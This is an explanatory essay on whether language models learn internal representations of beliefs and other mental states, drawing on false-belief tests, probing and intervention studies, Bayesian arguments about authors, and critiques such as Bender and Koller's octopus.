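# Whether Language Models Learn Representations of Mental States from Text

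## What it would mean for a language model to represent a mental state

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these networks. Nobody writes a theory of human psychology into them, yet they continue stories about mistaken, jealous or hopeful characters in ways that readers find sensible. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about why. Learning to predict text may give a model internal states that stand for what people believe, want and feel, or regularities of wording may be enough to explain these continuations. The terms of the dispute need care because people on both sides often cite evidence for a modest claim as if it settled a much stronger one.

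### Predicting the next word

Consider the unfinished sentence "Sally will look for her marble in the". A language model breaks it into tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could follow: a fair amount for "basket" or "box", next to nothing for "thunder". The probability of a whole text is the product of such predictions. In the notation of *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023),

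$$p(x) = p(\text{EOS} \mid x)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the word at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and EOS is a symbol that marks the end of the text. To generate writing, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* how a model gets from input to output. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, that carries no information about its neighbours. The model revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "look" may come to reflect that Sally is the one looking. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They change with the text, whereas the weights, the parameters that determine how each layer computes,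 stay the same. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the prediction depends only on the last token's vector in the last layer. Any information about Sally that affects the choice between "basket" and "box" therefore has to reach that vector.

A language model gets its weights from training. In pre-training, developers give the network the opening of an existing passage, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. If that token is "basket", a probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit, and a probability of nine tenths gives about 0.15 bits. Many such adjustments, on text from much of the internet, produce a base model, which is fluent but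 not especially useful to talk to. Developers then tune it in post-training, for example by having people rate alternative answers and making the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. An ability that the base model already has must come from predicting text, while one that appears only after post-training may come partly from those ratings.

Pre-training doesn't directly reward a correct view of Sally's mind, but some theorists argue that it does so indirectly, since what people write depends on what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein think the common objection that the system only predicts sequences confuses the goal of training with how a system achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. The analogy leaves open whether language models also do so.

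The idea that text alone could teach so much goes back to the distributional hypothesis, which holds that a learner can get much of a word's meaning from the words that appear around it. "Basket" and "box" both appear near "put", "carry" and "lid", so a network that has to predict missing words does better if it gives them similar vectors. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) traces the approach to early neural language models, which learned a vector for each word together with the probabilities of word sequences, so they could apply what they learned from one sentence to many others with similar words. Models can also learn facts about the world this way. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models. The distributional hypothesis is about word meaning, so it may explain how a model learns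 a useful vector for "thinks". But where Sally thinks her marble is depends on the events of one story, which may be new, so a model that tracks her belief has to work it out as it reads.

### Sally, Anne and the marble

Here, a mental state is a belief, desire, intention, emotion or piece of knowledge that someone attributes to a person or character. According to Leslie (1994), Premack and Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in 1978 for the ability to predict, explain and interpret behaviour in terms of such states.

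The best-known test of theory of mind comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which adapted a puppet play devised by Wimmer and Perner. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. Children give the right answer, the basket, from about the age of four. As Leslie (2000) explains, the child has to take account of two mental states: Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. The belief has to be false, because if it were true, a child could answer correctly by naming the marble's actual location without thinking about Sally.

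A child might also pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid of the object in its first location, Anne moves the object, and the child says where it will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but the child can answer without reasoning about beliefs. Small changes to the story like this one help separate an understanding of minds from other reasons for passing or failing.

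| What happens | Where the marble is | Where Sally will look | Where a photograph shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally leaves, then Anne moves the marble | Box | Basket | No photograph |
| Sally stays and watches Anne move it | Box | Box | No photograph |
| Sally photographs it in the basket, then watches Anne move it | Box | Box | Basket |

A system that only recorded the marble's previous location would do well on the top row and on the photograph, but it would incorrectly predict where Sally will look in the other two stories.

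### When an activation counts as a representation

In machine learning, "representation" is often just another word for an activation, and in that sense language models trivially represent things. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) favors the stricter notion that cognitive scientists use, in which saying that a system represents something helps explain what it gets right and wrong. A workable standard along these lines has three conditions: the activation carries information about the mental state, the model uses that information, and both remain true in new cases.

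Information has an exact definition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

Here $R$ is the internal state, $z$ is the feature it may represent, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of average surprise. The quantity is symmetric, so it also measures how much $R$ tells us about $z$. Suppose that in half of a set of stories Sally believes the marble is in the basket, and in the other half she believes it is in the box. Her belief then has an entropy of one bit. The activations carry one bit about her belief if it can always be determined from them, and zero bits if they are independent of it.

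Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a property from activations without access to the text. The standard demonstration is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board. Their probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Goldstein and Levinstein object that the activations might record only the list of moves, and that a powerful enough probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from the moves. Similarly, the activations contain Sally's story, since the model has just processed it, so a powerful enough probe could infer her belief even if the model never did.

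Whether a model uses the information in its activations therefore needs a separate test, called an intervention. Researchers deliberately change the activations and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In Othello-GPT, they changed the pattern for a black tile on a square to the pattern for a white one, and the model's moves changed to fit the altered board. Harding adds that a good intervention should remove or change the information about one property and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, which is difficult in practice. If the edit also damages the model's information about who Anne is, a changed answer is weak evidence that the model uses its information about Sally's belief.

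The requirement to generalise corresponds to what Yetman calls robust behaviour, which is behaviour that survives minor changes in circumstances. Herrmann and Levinstein showed why this matters when they re-examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model treated a statement as true. The probes had scored over 80 percent on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, which is about chance. The probes had found something that coincided with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

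Harding's list also includes the condition that the state should be capable of misrepresenting. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this more as a check on theories of representation than as something that fixes what a state represents, and the working standard can do the same. The condition still helps distinguish Sally's error from an error by the model. When Sally wrongly believes the marble is in the basket, a model that encodes her as believing "basket" is correct, and it misrepresents her only if it encodes her as believing "box".

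Philosophers have proposed further requirements, for instance that the structure of the internal states should mirror the structure of what they represent. The three conditions will not satisfy everyone, but experimenters can test them.

### Four claims about one story

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement over theory of mind in language models to researchers using "has theory of mind" in two senses. It can mean that a model gives the same answers as people, or that it reaches them by the same computation, which infers someone's mental states from their observed actions. Two further claims, about a model's activations, fall between these.

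The behavioural claim is that a model answers like someone who tracks minds. To support it, one would want the model to answer "basket" for the classic story and "box" when Sally watches the move, across many wordings and with objects and places it is unlikely to have met together. One would also want to know how well a much simpler model does. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, reproduced a positive result about grammar with a model that only counts short word sequences and with another trained on scrambled input, so the original result could not have been good evidence of grammatical knowledge. Even a very good score doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who hears that animals show self-recognition by touching a red dot on their forehead when they see it in a mirror. The engineer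 programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot passes the test without recognising itself.

The encoding claim is that a model's activations carry information about Sally's belief. The evidence would be a probe that outputs "basket" in the classic story and "box" in both stories where Sally watches, although the marble ends up in the box every time. The photograph matters because it gives the probe an out-of-date location that nobody believes in. Showing that a model tracks objects is a weaker result. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li and colleagues probed a model for facts about a described world, such as whether a chest contained a key. An equivalent probe for the marble would output "box" in every row of the table, whatever Sally believed.

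A further claim is that these encodings cause the model's answers. The most telling test uses the story in which Sally watches the marble being moved. Researchers would change the activations so that they encode Sally as believing the marble is in the basket, then have the model complete two sentences. "Sally will look for her marble in the" should now end in "basket", and "The marble is really in the" should still end in "box". If both answers change, the intervention has probably altered the model's record of where the marble is, or just made the word "basket" more likely.

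The resemblance claim, that a model's encodings are like human ones, is the most demanding, partly because it is unsettled how people understand mental states. Hu and colleagues list several proposals: people may use something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions to infer those states from behavior, they may simulate the other person with their own decision-making, or they may go fairly directly from visible cues to mental states. With Sally's story, one could test whether models and people make mistakes on the same variants, or whether stories that produce similar activations in a model are also represented similarly by people. Agreement would be some evidence of resemblance, but the underlying computations could still be quite different.

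One claim can be true of a model while another is false. A model's activations could encode Sally's belief while the model still answers "box", because no later computation uses the encoding. Encodings could also reliably drive a model's answers even if the model doesn't work the way people do.

### Whose belief?

Chalmers proposes explaining AI systems through their attitudes to propositions, a project he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something true or false, such as that the marble is in the basket. Sally's belief is one attitude to that proposition, and wanting it to be true or supposing it would be others. Finding that the concepts of marble and basket are active in a model therefore shows very little about which proposition the model represents or what attitude it has to it. In Chalmers's example, a system with the concepts "kill" and "humans" active could be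 representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

To represent Sally's belief, a model needs to represent the proposition, the attitude of believing, and Sally as the believer. Its activations also have to link the three, since Anne believes something else. Work by Feng and colleagues, which Chalmers discusses, suggests how this might work. They trained one probe for names, another for countries, and a third for which name goes with which country, so they could read out facts such as that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers thinks such methods need much more development, and he notes that probes suit belief-like attitudes much better than goals. That is a gap for theory of mind, because Sally will go to the basket only if she wants the marble as well as believing it is there.

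A belief that a model attributes to Sally also differs from the model's own beliefs. In the classic story, a model that follows events should treat both "the marble is in the box" and "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" as true. A probe for what the model itself takes to be true should therefore indicate the box, and a probe for Sally's belief should indicate the basket. Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's own belief-like states to be mostly accurate where one would expect the model to be right, coherent with one another, uniform across subject matters, and used when the model produces its output. Accuracy in this sense is the wrong test for the content of Sally's belief, because her belief is false in the story.

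Researchers also dispute whether a model has beliefs of its own. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Chalmers avoids part of the problem by using "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind; even a thermostat plausibly has a representation of the current temperature and a target. In later work, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he speaks of "quasi-beliefs". He defines them as interpretivists define belief, but only to stipulate how he uses the new word (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

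A model could meet all three conditions for representing Sally's belief without experiencing anything, because a representation need not be conscious. Cognitive scientists routinely posit representations that people aren't aware of, such as the parse trees they use to understand a sentence. Chalmers argues that inferring conscious states from a model's computations may require a scientific theory of how such states arise, and that interpreting the activations would not supply one.

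## Why predicting text might require inferring minds

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that next-word prediction indirectly rewards a network for tracking what authors believe and want. He claims that models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form partial and approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's writer and of people the text mentions. He claims that these representations then shape what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind shapes what the person writes. These are versions of the encoding claim and the causal claim about Sally's story, and his argument about next-word prediction is a reason to expect both.

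### Authors as hidden causes

Andreas starts from a standard model of agency that he credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs $B$ about the state of the world and desires $D$, which rank the states the world might be in. From these it forms an intention $I$. A writer's intention is to communicate something, and it results in an utterance $U$. A body of text then comes about in three steps:

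$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". An author comes from the population, the author's beliefs and desires produce an intention, and the intention produces text. Andreas admits that this is a simplification, since people also write out of emotion and some text comes from automated processes with no intention behind them.

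A language model in training sees only $U$. It learns the distribution of texts over all authors together, and one might expect this to give it the voice of nobody in particular. But the opening of a text rules most authors out. Andreas imagines a passage that sets out to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, yet a plausible continuation depends on what else such a person would believe. In general, the best prediction is an average over possible authors, weighted by how likely each one is given the text so far:

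$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{B,D} p(\text{next} \mid B, D, \text{text})\; p(B, D \mid \text{text})$$

Bayes's theorem supplies the weights. The probability of an author after reading the text (the posterior) is proportional to how common such authors are (the prior) times how likely they were to write that text (the likelihood):

$$p(B, D \mid \text{text}) \propto p(\text{text} \mid B, D)\; p(B, D)$$

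Suppose a forum about the Moon landings has two kinds of author. Most believe that astronauts landed on the Moon. The rest believe that NASA staged it, and want to convince everyone else. A post opens by remarking that the flag seems to flutter in the photographs, and the question is whether the next word will be "fake". With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

| Author believes | Prior | Likelihood of the opening | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of "fake" next |
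|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landings happened | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| NASA staged them | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The products sum to 0.20, and dividing each by that sum gives posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6. A predictor that learned nothing about the author from the opening would give "fake" a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.18. One that used the posteriors would give it 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.44.

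If the next word is "fake", the better predictor's training penalty is 1.18 bits instead of 2.47, a reduction of 1.29 bits. If another word comes next, its penalty is 0.55 bits higher, scoring only whether the word was "fake". Because "fake" follows such openings 44 percent of the time, the better predictor's penalty is about 0.26 bits lower on average. Training adjusts the weights to make reductions of this kind wherever they are possible.

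Text prediction pushes a model to distinguish between authors' mental states only when the difference shows up in their writing. A satirist who accepts the moon landings and wants to mock the doubters might write the same opening as a real doubter, and no predictor could tell the two apart until their words diverged. Andreas's claims also cover people mentioned in a text, but the sum over authors doesn't establish that part without further argument. Sally, for example, isn't the author of her story. To predict where she will look, a model needs to know what the author takes her to believe, and that depends much more on the events of the story than on which kinds of people write stories.

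### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas invented an encyclopedia to test whether a network trained on text would learn to distinguish its authors. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe every proposition in a set A, a third believe every proposition in a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model that keeps a running summary of what it has read, on 10,000 of these articles without labels showing who wrote them. A probe identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network with the average activation for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89 percent of the time.

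That 98 percent is probably close to the best possible score. Suppose each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything will then draw five propositions from a single set one time in 16, and will be indistinguishable from an author with narrower beliefs. Under these assumptions the best possible score is 97.9 percent. However, to reach it the network needs only a record of which set the propositions so far came from. In such a small world that record contains the same information as an inference about the author, so a probe can't show which of them the network has.

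The results Andreas collects from models of real text leave a similar doubt. Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a rating was favourable. Fixing the unit at an extreme value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas takes the unit to represent the reviewer's intention to praise or complain, though it might equally represent praising and complaining words. Lin and colleagues tested models on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 percent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20 percent, although neither prompt contained any information about the questions. The models may have inferred what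 the author was trying to do, or they may only have matched the style of texts in which true sentences are common. Andreas says the experiments show representations of narrow aspects of belief, desire and intention that are useful for specific tasks, but no general-purpose representation of any of them.

### What the formula leaves open

The sum over beliefs and desires is a theorem of probability that holds for any variables $B$ and $D$, even the author's height and shoe size. It determines the best prediction, 0.44 in the example, but not how a network computes it. A network could store 0.44 for that particular opening, or approximate it by learning that "flag", "flutter" and "photographs" often precede "fake", and neither method requires representing a belief about NASA.

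The variable that matters may not be psychological either. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) gives the same kind of sum for any training data that mix several sources, and uses it to explain why predictions improve as a text goes on and its source becomes clearer. The sources could be websites, genres or languages as easily as people. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove that any pair of random sequences unfolding together can be described as the behaviour of two agents that respond to each other. This weakens any argument from the formula alone, because the fact that a text can be described as the work of an agent with beliefs is no evidence about what goes on inside a network that predicts it.

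Andreas's argument depends on the premise that inferring an author's beliefs is an efficient way to predict text. There are far too many possible openings for a network to store separate predictions for each. Whether an author thinks NASA faked the moon landings affects thousands of later words as well as the next one, so a network with limited capacity would do well to compute one quantity representing that belief and reuse it for each prediction. This is plausible, but only experiments can show whether training produces such a network.

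### Networks that track hidden states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, ran such an experiment with text generated by hidden Markov models, so they knew its hidden causes exactly. A hidden Markov model has a handful of internal states, and at each step it emits a token and moves from one state to another according to fixed probabilities. An observer sees the tokens and has to infer the state. Researchers in this area call the observer's probabilities for the states a "belief state". "Posterior" is a safer term here, because these probabilities describe the predictor's uncertainty about its source and have nothing to do with a character's belief about a marble.

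The posterior changes with every token. If $\eta$ is the current list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and the machine emits token $x$, the new list is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another. Dividing by the denominator, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the list sum to one. This repeats the forum calculation for each token, but with a source that can change state along the way.

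One of the machines in the paper emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 can work out that the random digit is next. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Although they have different beliefs about where the machine is in its cycle, both should give the next digit a one-half probability of being 1. Their predictions for the digit after that should differ. The observer who saw 01 can be sure it will be 0, while the one who saw 10 should give 1 a probability of three quarters. A predictor that kept only what it needed for the next digit would have to recover the distinction between these beliefs later. Shai and colleagues note that, in theory, a recurrent network must retain the distinction to predict as well as possible. It is much less obvious that transformers,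 the kind of network behind current language models, must do so, since they can look back at earlier tokens.

The transformers did retain it. On a process with three hidden states, the posteriors that an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64-number vectors to these posteriors, and the mapped vectors reproduced the fractal. It emerged gradually over training and collapsed when they shuffled which posterior went with which text. In another process, many different posteriors lead to the same next-token prediction, and the network still kept information not needed to predict the next token. Distances between the posteriors read from the activations matched distances between the true posteriors with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

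Perfect prediction doesn't require a linear representation of the posterior, although ordinary training happened to produce one. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts the second process perfectly but doesn't represent the posterior linearly, so the gap in Andreas's argument is real.

Computing the posterior exactly means updating it one token at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention in a one-layer network adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, as if each were independent evidence. The rest of the layer then turns this sum into something close to the exact posterior.

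*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on whether a network would keep beliefs separate from everything else it tracks. The researchers ran five independent hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing visible indicated that there were five. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10, and the network used about 10. Early in training, it tended to track the processes separately even when they weren't really independent and doing so reduced its accuracy.

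Ehrlich and colleagues then trained transformers on pairs of simple machines that respond to each other's outputs. The networks kept a separate posterior for each machine. When the researchers replaced one of these with the posterior from a different history, the network's predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to what the replacement implied, although this kind of editing worked less well on some other processes. Of the toy experiments, this one comes closest to representing Sally's state of mind separately from Anne's. However, a story is a very coarse record of what its characters do, and the separation between posteriors can break down when the network sees only a coarser record of what the machines do.

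### Why human authors are a harder case

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the hidden states that, together with chance, generated all of the network's input. Nobody knows the corresponding variables for English. As Shai, Marzen and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Their theory picks out the distinctions among past texts that affect what text is likely to follow. These need not match the distinctions we make with "believes" and "wants". To predict the forum post, a model might only need to represent that the author sounds like a Moon-landing sceptic, without separately representing what the author thinks happened in 1969.

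The 2024 experiments were also small, using three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A full posterior for natural language would need more dimensions than a network has, so a language model could only hold a compressed version, and the theory does not yet predict what information that version would keep. The hidden states in these experiments are also not about anything, and they lack the person, attitude and proposition that a belief involves.

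In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six ordinary open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The researchers designed most of these processes themselves, so the models had probably not been trained on them. Linear probes recovered the posterior over hidden states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, and replacing it with a different posterior shifted the models' predictions to match. That is impressive for models that nobody trained on this task. Still, the model the researchers report in most detail typically predicted no better than a rule that uses only the last three to five letters, and they selected processes on which the models did well. They also can't rule out that their interventions worked through the part of the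 posterior that amounts to a next-token prediction.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, also used a known hidden state, but in text that looked like English. While one model wrote, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, switching between them according to a hidden Markov chain. A small network trained on this text partly tracked the hidden state, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It picked the right state 58 percent of the time, against 76 percent for an ideal observer. A comparison network was trained on text where the direction switched at random, so there was no order to learn, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the first network's success therefore came from recognising each state by its traces in the words.

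There is even less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B on web text for groups of features arranged as a posterior over three or more states would be. Five of the 13 candidates passed the main test, in which the whole arrangement had to predict upcoming tokens better than any single feature in it. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The strongest candidate seems to distinguish first, second and third person, and the other twelve have labels such as formality, sentence complexity and grammatical role. If these are posteriors, they are about grammar and style. Probes for characters' beliefs would test more directly whether models also track what someone believes.

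### The octopus on the cable

Some critics doubt that text contains the information Andreas's argument requires. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate, which usually concern things outside language. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which is very good at statistics but has never seen anything on land, taps the cable. After listening for long enough, it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It can handle small talk, and when the islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, a compliment is a good enough reply. But when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what would help. Bender and Koller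 conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

Andreas agrees with Bender and Koller that the training data lacks communicative intent, but he argues that intentions leave traces in the text itself. An octopus that had listened for a year could learn that one islander asks about ships when she wants to leave and sends short messages when she is angry. The octopus argument doesn't rule out that the octopus could have an internal state that corresponds to her wanting to leave, and use it to predict her next message, without knowing what a ship is.

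The argument has more force against a richer reading of what the octopus has learned. If a model learns "marble" and "basket" only as patterns, it is fair to ask whether its state represents Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket or just something that predicts the word "basket". People who think words get their content from contact with things will say it just predicts the word, while those who think a word's place among other words gives it at least some content will be more willing to say it represents the belief. Probes and interventions on a text-only model won't end that disagreement, because both camps could accept the same results.

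The bear example is different because Bender and Koller use it to make a prediction about behaviour. Their octopus has heard only two people chatting, while a language model's training text includes a lot about bears. The example could be changed to an emergency that the training text doesn't cover, but the argument would then predict failure in new situations, which can be tested. Bender and Koller also allow that a system might learn some meaning if its training data linked words to things outside language, so their argument applies most directly to base models trained on text alone.

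### Culture without a mind behind it

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, more like writing, print or libraries than like intelligent agents. Farrell explains the reasoning in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Programmable Mutter). People find things out by experimenting on the world, and culture stores and transmits what they find. Language models summarise and recombine what culture has stored, but they have no direct contact with the things it describes. They are therefore poor at working out the structure of a new and changing world, and worse than children at discovering new causal relationships. On this view, culture is a collection of formulas, templates, tropes and stereotypes, and much apparent insight consists of combining them.

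Viewing language models as a cultural technology, like a library, suggests that they can continue stories about mental states by reusing familiar patterns. Fiction is full of jealous husbands who search coat pockets, and a model that has absorbed this pattern can continue such a story sensibly without working out what the husband believes. This explanation works well for stock situations. It's less satisfying for a new story in which four people know different things about where a key is, because no familiar pattern gives the answer, and continuing the story correctly requires keeping track of who saw what. If a model does this, which a library doesn't, the cultural technology view may still be right about where the model's knowledge came from and how people should use it, but it doesn't explain the tracking.

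The view is therefore easier to combine with Andreas's argument than it first appears. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) roughly combines the two. It treats models as instruments for predicting human culture but denies that they are best understood as humanlike minds, and it describes these commitments as "in mild tension". The tension seems manageable as long as a model can represent someone's belief without being anything like that person.

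### Copying minds instead of learning about them

Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley, grants the models more than Farrell and his co-authors do. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real things. *The Cave Allegory Revisited* puts GPT in a deeper cave, where it can't see the shadows and only hears the prisoners talk. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) asks what a system in roughly that position has learned. He suggests that models may get their abilities by observing the human mind through its written output and copying what it does, which he calls "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". If so, a simple training method could produce humanlike abilities without resembling the way people acquire them. He thinks this explains why models that learn to predict video haven't matched those that learn to predict text. People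 have already turned experience into concepts, and a text model can copy those concepts without learning how to form them.

Levine objects to the idea that language models show us how people learn, but his view of representation is close to Andreas's. He argues that to copy how people reason about each other, a model would need something that functions as a belief or a desire. His argument has the same gap as Andreas's, because a model can reproduce the output of a process without reproducing its working parts. The hand-built transformer is a small-scale example.

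Some evidence also suggests that not everything in these models comes from human minds. Quanta Magazine reports that models trained on entirely different types of data can develop similar internal representations, possibly because the data describe the same world. That explanation would weaken Levine's account for physical objects and places, which models can learn about from pictures without relying on anyone's writing. It would weaken the account less for mental states, which cameras don't record directly.

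A model trained on text predicts better when it matches what people write about minds, whether or not it is true. If novelists always have liars look away, a model trained on novels should predict that liars look away, even if real liars don't. Next-word prediction on those novels does not reward the model for correcting such errors, though later training might remove them.

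## How far word statistics explain answers to false-belief tests

Developmental psychologists have long asked whether children learn about minds partly by hearing people talk about them. By the age of four, when children begin to pass the Sally-Anne test, they have heard a great deal about what other people think, want and have forgotten. According to the language-exposure hypothesis, this talk helps them grasp that a belief can differ from reality. Other psychologists think the ability is mostly an evolved adaptation, or that it grows out of social life. A model trained only on text learns from language alone, so its answers to false-belief tests bear on this dispute as well as on what models represent.

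### What children learn from talk about minds

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones et al., 2022) describes three ways language might help children learn about mental states. Verbs such as "know" and "believe" refer to states that nobody can see. Conversation exposes children to people who know different things. And some sentence structures can describe mistaken beliefs. For example, "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies" can be true even if Fred stayed at home.

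Most deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom sign fluently, so many get full access to a language years late. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported in 1995 that most of a group of deaf children aged eight to thirteen failed a version of the Sally-Anne test. Deafness itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because Brenda Schick and colleagues found in 2007 that deaf children who had signed with deaf parents from birth did about as well as hearing children. The deaf children with hearing parents were behind even on tests that required very little language, so they probably hadn't just misunderstood the questions.

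This evidence is correlational. Children who learn to sign late miss out on jokes, quarrels and explanations as well as verbs and grammar, and any of these could affect their performance on false-belief tests.

Training studies can establish a cause because the experimenters decide which training each child gets. In 2003 Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg took preschoolers who were failing false-belief tests and gave some of them practice with sentences about what somebody had said, which have the same grammar as "she thinks that...". Others practised relative clauses, as in "the girl who...". The first group got better at false-belief tests and the second didn't. So practice with a particular kind of sentence can improve children's answers. But a short course of training can't show that children normally learn this way, or that language would have been enough without the years these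 children had already spent among people.

### One story in sixteen versions

Trott, Jones and colleagues wanted to know how much a learner could pick up from language alone. They wrote 12 new stories, so that the stories could not have been in any model's training data, and made 16 versions of each, for a total of 192 passages. In one story, Sean puts his book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket, and then Anna comes in. In the true-belief version, Sean watches her move the book to the basket, then goes to the kitchen. In the false-belief version, he goes to the kitchen first and she moves the book while he is away. In both versions, he comes back and wants to read.

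The last sentence is either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The researchers also varied which location the story mentions first and which it mentions last. Each of the four features has two options, which gives 16 versions.

The researchers don't ask the model a question. They read off the probabilities it gives to the two locations as the next word and compute the log odds:

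$$L = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{box})}{p(\text{basket})}$$

A positive value favours the box, the book's old location, and a negative value favours the basket, where it is now. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the sign. With invented probabilities, the four main versions of Sean's story might come out like this:

| Did Sean see the move? | Last sentence | p(box) | p(basket) | Log odds | Correct? |
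|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | "thinks" | 0.48 | 0.06 | 3 | Yes |
| No | "goes to get" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | "thinks" | 0.24 | 0.12 | 1 | No |
| Yes | "goes to get" | 0.10 | 0.40 | −2 | Yes |

This model is right three times out of four. It is also sensitive to what Sean saw, because its log odds average 2 when he missed the move and −0.5 when he watched it. A model can be sensitive in this way without being accurate. If the last value were 1 instead of −2, the log odds would still be higher on average when Sean missed the move, but the model would always choose the box and score only 50 percent.

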